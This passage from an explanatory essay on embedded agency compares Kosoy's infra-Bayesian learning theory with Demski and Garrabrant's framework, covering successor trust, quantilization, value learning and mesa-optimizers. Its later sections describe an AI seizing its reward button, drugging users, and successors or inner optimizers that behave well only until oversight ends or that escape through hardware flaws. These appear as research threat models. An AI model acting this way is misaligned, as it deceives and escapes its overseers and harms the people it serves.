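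Kosoy has since sketched what learning could mean here. The agent would first experiment with programs, then use the results to plan in the physical world. Because of traps, the guarantee would cover only what the agent learns about programs, not what it learns about physics. She has proposed a definition but has not proved that any agent meets it.

Kosoy and Appel proved that their theory agrees with the ordinary one when the world has a boundary between agent and environment, provided the agent's computer isn't simulating the agent. The agreement fails for some problems involving predictors. If the predictor Omega simulates a selfish agent, the agent counts what happens to the simulation as happening to itself. The results on Newcomb-like problems therefore don't automatically carry over.

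### A reduction or new foundations?

Kosoy has good reasons to count physicalism as part of her programme. Its test for which programs are running fails without imprecise hypotheses, and its rule about false memories comes from what an agent needs to learn, not from a view about the right answer to some puzzle.

But the theory also needs concepts that learning theory doesn't supply, including a universe that runs programs, an agent that knows its own source code, and goals about computations. Kosoy and Appel wrote that they justified the bridge transform mostly by its pleasing mathematical properties. The 2021 and 2025 versions can give different answers about whether a program is running, and no regret bound favours one over the other. The theory also treats a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about computations, which is a claim about what exists rather than about what an agent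 can learn. Kosoy later renamed the theory "formal computational realism" and remarked that one could even see it as a rejection of physicalism for this reason.

Ogren argues that the theory is probably on the right track because Kosoy and Appel built it to solve the problem of privilege, and it also turned out to help with unobserved goals, copies and decision theory. This is some evidence for the theory, but part of its success comes from its definitions. For instance, questions about the number of copies don't arise because the theory doesn't define such a number.

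The reduction would be more convincing if a dualistic learner could discover physicalism from experience. AIXI can't, because a physicalist hypothesis has to include the agent's own source code, and AIXI has no finite code. Kosoy thinks a metacognitive agent might, because its computer may be able to run a short version of the agent's program. Physicalism would then be one more hypothesis for an ordinary learner. She would still want the theory to analyse what such an agent ends up believing.

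The theory currently supports Demski and Garrabrant's view that new basic concepts are needed, and Kosoy's view that imprecise hypotheses are useful for stating them. Settling the middle claim requires a regret bound, and there isn't one. Both problems therefore remain open, although each now has a precise proposed solution.

### Models at several levels of detail

An agent smaller than the world must usually think about tables and chairs instead of atoms. Demski and Garrabrant ask how it should decide when to switch to a more accurate model, and how it should translate between models that don't match. If two models contradict each other, the conflict might be harmless, since the coarse model is only an approximation, or it might mean that one of them needs serious revision. They think standard probability theory doesn't explain this well. They also point out that everything people value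 seems to exist only in high-level models, which may be why our values survive changes in our understanding of physics.

Imprecise hypotheses help when a coarse model is vague but true. If an engineer's rule puts the sag of a beam between 1 and 3 centimetres and a detailed simulation gives 2.2, the simulation refines the rule. Kosoy and Appel proved that in the original version of physicalism, such a refinement can only add information about which programs are running. It adds none if the extra detail depends on the programs only through the coarse description. But if the rule gives exactly 2 centimetres, it contradicts the simulation, and these results don't apply.

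The agent also has to find useful coarse models and plan with them. A hundred objects with ten possible states each have 10^100 joint states, too many to list. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore calls for a new language for describing worlds made of parts and processes at different scales of space and time. One candidate can combine parts that don't interact and arrange processes in a hierarchy from slow to fast. An agent can find the best policy for any world described this way in time polynomial in the description's length. Kosoy lists regret bounds for this language as future work and expects it to need more operations. Kosoy, Demski and Garrabrant do not claim to know how an agent should move between levels, or what it should do when two useful models disagree.

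## Delegation, misleading proxies and optimizers inside the agent

An agent that is too small to work everything out can delegate some of the work to a tool, a successor or one of its own parts. The last two groups of problems in *Embedded Agency*, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, are about how this can go wrong. They get much less attention in the debate with Kosoy than Newcomb's problem does.

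### Trusting a smarter successor

Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor and keeping one's own goals over time. Emmy's future self is another part of her environment, and she needs it to pursue what she wants now. She can't check its decisions in advance, because a successor she could predict in every detail would be no smarter than she is. People trust their future selves in a small way when they plan the route to a new city but not each step along it. Vingean reflection is the problem of trusting a mind one can't predict.

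Standard Bayesian theory can't describe this kind of trust, because its ideal agent has nothing left to work out. If the agent knows that its later self will choose well, it also knows what that self will choose. In updateless decision theory, the earlier self's task is even harder, because it has to choose a response to every possible observation. With ten actions and 20 possible observations, the earlier self has to compare 10^20 policies, while the later self compares only ten actions.

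Early work on the problem used agents that take an action only if they can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe. Suppose such an agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster.

1. Building the successor is an action, so the agent must first prove that building it is safe.
2. The agent can't foresee what the successor will do. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in T that each of its actions is safe.
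3. The agent therefore needs T to prove, for every possible action, "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if T can already prove that the action is safe.
5. If T proved it about every action, T would prove that every action is safe, including fatal ones.

So the agent can trust the successor only with actions it has checked itself, which defeats the purpose of building one. This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but then each generation would have a weaker system than the one before. A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested approving any successor that obeys the same rule, and asked how much it would matter that no successor could then improve its logic. Trusting one's later self for no reason is also a problem, since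 an agent that always relies on tomorrow's self to do a task may never do it.

Demski's recent work on tiling uses probabilities instead of proofs. *Seeking Collaborators* calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, proves a tiling result for an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes one assumption and shows that the resulting error doesn't grow. If the agent undervalues its later self's choice by at most ε, no self-modification looks more than ε better than leaving itself alone. The error still has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, and nobody has shown that it does.

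According to his profile on the website of MATS, a research mentoring programme, Abram Demski now gives decision theory a lower priority. His new project models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, to study when one should trust the other.

Kosoy said on AXRP that self-improvement is another case of non-realizability, since the agent has to model itself, and that infra-Bayesianism can therefore help here too.

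An imprecise hypothesis can express this kind of trust. Suppose Emmy can earn 5 coins a day on her own, and one of her hypotheses is that a certain successor will earn her at least 8 a day, by whatever means. If she learns that this is true, she should put the successor in charge, and she doesn't need to predict its moves. If she has only a few candidate successors and can always end a trial, this is the problem of the slot machines with imprecise payouts, and she can learn which successor guarantees the most.

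A permanent transfer of power may be a trap, and trials can't rule this out, because a successor that behaves well only while Emmy can still dismiss it would pass them all. Theorems therefore support Kosoy's claim when the agent can take back control, but the claim is only a proposal when it can't. Non-realizability explains why Emmy can't predict her successor, but not what would justify trusting it the first time.

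### Goodhart's law and quantilization

A successor needs instructions, and these are usually only an approximation of what its maker wants. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways this happens when an agent maximizes a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal:

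- Regressional: the proxy is a noisy measure of the goal, so the option with the highest score usually owes some of that score to luck.
- Causal: the proxy goes along with the goal but doesn't produce it. Carrying an umbrella won't make it rain.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal among ordinary options but not among the extreme ones that a powerful optimizer finds.
- Adversarial: another agent manipulates the proxy.

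A Bayesian can avoid being misled by noise if its prior describes the noise correctly. Suppose players' skill is usually within a point or two of zero, and a faulty test adds or subtracts 10 at random. A player who scores 11 almost certainly has a skill of 1, and one who scores −8 almost certainly has a skill of 2, so the Bayesian picks the second. The extremal form is harder to handle, because the agent's prior would have to anticipate faults in the plans that look best under that prior.

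Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization for the extremal form, which limits how strongly the agent optimizes. The designer supplies a trusted distribution over plans, such as the plans a person might choose. The agent ranks these plans by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction of the distribution.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and the proxy is right about 999 of them. The remaining plan has the highest score, 100, but is really worth −900. The average error across all the plans is 1 point.

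| Agent picks from | Chance of the bad plan | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single best plan | 100% | 100 | −900 |
| The top 1% | 10% | 91 | −9 |
| The top 10% | 1% | 70.3 | 60.3 |
| All the plans | 0.1% | 50.05 | 49.05 |

In general, if the average error under the trusted distribution is at most c and the agent samples from the top fraction f, it overestimates the value of its choice by at most c/f on average. In this example, the bound is 10 points for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. The table also illustrates one of Demski and Garrabrant's worries. Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the proxy score, so the agent seems to be improving, but the true value falls below zero. They also ask where the trusted distribution and the error estimate would come from, and why a quantilizer that rewrites itself would keep quantilizing.

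Infra-Bayesianism offers a reason. Appel's essay *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* applies the worst-case rule to uncertainty about the goal instead of the world. The agent knows only a bound on the average difference between its proxy and the true goal under the trusted distribution, and Murphy chooses where the errors fall. In the example, Murphy has 1,000 points of error to distribute. If the agent is certain to pick one plan, Murphy puts all the error there. If it spreads its choice evenly over 100 plans, it loses at most 10 points on average. The last column of the table therefore also gives the worst case for each policy, and of the four, the agent prefers the top 10%.

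Appel credits Taylor and Kosoy with the original result that quantilization is the best response to this kind of uncertainty, and generalizes it to other limits on the error. For example, if the limit applies to each plan separately, Murphy can't concentrate the damage on one plan, so the agent may as well take the plan that looks best.

Randomizing can be strictly better than any single plan for the worst-case agent, whereas for an ordinary goal a random mixture of plans is optimal only if every plan in it is. Appel proves that a worst-case agent never expects to gain by adopting a different goal later, provided it updates in a way that takes account of its plans for other situations. This addresses the usual objection to agents that randomize, which is that they would do better to rewrite themselves as maximizers. The theorem assumes that the agent can always find the best policy, so it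 doesn't cover a successor that is better at finding policies.

One commenter argued that Appel had assumed away most of the difficulty by assuming a limit on error. If the limit is correct, plans to build a dangerous maximizer must be very unlikely under the trusted distribution, and an ordinary quantilizer is already stable. In practice, building an optimizer may be the easiest way to do something difficult, so such plans could make up most of the top fraction. The commenter also asked how anyone could show that a distribution is safe without sampling its most dangerous plans.

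This objection is convincing. Quantilization is provably a special case of infra-Bayesianism, but the agent doesn't learn anything about its goal, and the guarantee is only as good as the distribution and error limit that someone gives it. Goodhart's law also isn't specific to embedded agents, since Alexei would have the same trouble if someone gave him the wrong score to maximize.

### Learning what someone else wants

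The agent would need no proxy if it could aim at what people actually want. AIXI's programmers could press a button to reward it when they are pleased, but AIXI's best plan would then be to seize the button, which is called wireheading. Demski and Garrabrant describe Daniel Dewey's fix, in which the agent judges plans by its current estimate of what is valuable, not by how much reward it will receive, so it has no reason to seize the button. However, the agent still has to learn what is valuable, and if it learns this from people's preferences, it might give people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

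A regret bound can't settle this, because it measures losses against a goal that someone has already chosen. An agent that seizes the button may have zero regret. The reduction to learning theory stops here unless the theory can also explain where the goal should come from.

Kosoy's attempt at this is Physicalist Superimitation, since renamed Computational Superimitation. It uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, her theory of which programs the universe runs. As *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* outlines it, an AI would take three steps for each of its hypotheses about the universe:

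1. It finds all the agents among the programs that the universe runs, using Kosoy's measure of how well a program serves some goal.
2. It identifies the user by cause and effect. For example, the AI might start out in a room where the user reads everything on its screen and it watches the user through a camera. No other agent would be in such a short causal loop with it. If a hypothesis contains no such agent, or several, the AI discards the hypothesis.
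3. It infers the user's goal from the user's program as it was before the AI had any influence.

The AI then chooses the policy that does best on average over its hypotheses, judging the policy under each hypothesis by the goal the user has in that hypothesis. The AI gains nothing by drugging the user, because the goal comes from the user's past. It can achieve the goal better than the user can because it has more computing power.

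Non-realizability is less of an obstacle here than when Emmy has to trust a successor. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy points out that a learner with enough computing power could have a human mind among its hypotheses, even though the world as a whole is far too complex for that. This works only when the agent doing the modeling is smarter than the one being modeled.

A harder problem is that there may be no definite goal to find. Demski and Garrabrant imagine trying to help a toddler, who may seem to want almost anything if you ask the right questions. Kosoy replies that asking whether an AI is good for us already assumes that we have values, at least approximately. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a fair defence of assuming that we have values, but it doesn't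 show that her measure would find the right ones.

Kosoy expects that an AI can infer a goal perfectly only from an ideally rational agent, whose performance nobody could improve. With a real person, the AI's mistakes about the goal might cancel out its advantage in pursuing it. She conjectured that two goals must be nearly equivalent if they lead an ideal agent to exactly the same policy. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might hold.

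The plan also needs the AI's prior to be reasonably close to the user's, since experience can't correct every difference in a world with traps. And it needs a room with no other agents in it. Kosoy calls the whole plan informal and fairly speculative, and there is not yet a proof that it would work.

### Optimizers inside the learner

Nobody can specify every part of a complex agent in advance, so the agent has to search a large set of possible programs for one that works. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the program it finds may itself be an optimizer (a "mesa-optimizer") whose goal merely correlated with the intended one during the search. A search for a good pizza-maker might find something that enjoys kneading dough. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproduction, but people want many other things.

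A capable mesa-optimizer might realize that it is being selected and behave well until the selection ends. Testing can't rule this out, because even a very short program can print 1 a total of 10^100 times and then print 0, and no test would last long enough to expose it. Among programs of a given length that eventually print 0, the longest wait before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of that length.

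Learning theory has a strong answer to part of this problem. A regret bound proved for a complete algorithm limits the losses from its behavior, whatever the cause, including any optimizer that arises inside it. But the bound doesn't restrict when those losses occur. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a regret of 1,000 over a million steps allows 1,000 terrible steps, and a hostile optimizer could save them for the worst moment. Any lasting damage from those steps would also count as regret, but a world where such damage is possible contains traps, and ordinary regret bounds don't exist there.

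Kosoy's delegative agent, which leaves risky steps to a trusted advisor, has a regret bound even in environments with traps. A hypothesis that predicts well in order to mislead the agent can't cause a disaster as long as the agent's finite list of hypotheses still includes the true one. This theorem is the closest learning theory comes to solving the problem.

For agents that can't have such a list, Kosoy treats the problem as a difference in beliefs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls an AI aligned if it pursues the user's goal as well as possible, judged by the user's beliefs. An AI that starts from very different beliefs may come to accept a hypothesis the user would reject, such as the one Christiano worries about, that distant simulators are producing everything the AI sees.

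Physicalism is supposed to prevent this disagreement. Since the AI watches the user closely, simulators who want to fool it must simulate the user as well. A physicalist user would think they might be in that simulation, so the user and the AI should assign roughly the same probability to the simulation hypothesis. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence will generally reach similar beliefs. But she notes that a crude simulation of the user might be enough to fool the AI, and that people may not be physicalist agents at all. In her shortform, she also considers designing an "atheist prior" that excludes simulators, but thinks this might be very difficult in practice.

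Alexei could also hold misleading hypotheses, so they don't depend on embeddedness. Embeddedness adds a danger from the computation itself. An agent certain that running programs has no side effects might simulate a hostile agent that exploits a hardware flaw and escapes. A regret bound for a dualistic agent doesn't cover this, because it includes only the effects of the agent's official actions. Kosoy suggests slightly randomizing the exact code the agent runs, which she thinks may be related to quantilization, but she has no theorem.

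Physicalist Superimitation doesn't address optimizers that arise in the search for a practical algorithm. It specifies what the AI should optimize but not how, and Demski and Garrabrant are concerned with the how. Kosoy hopes her measure of agency will help explain how agents form by accident. The measure currently depends on the length of the shortest program that describes a goal, which no algorithm can compute in general, so it can't yet be used to inspect a real learner.
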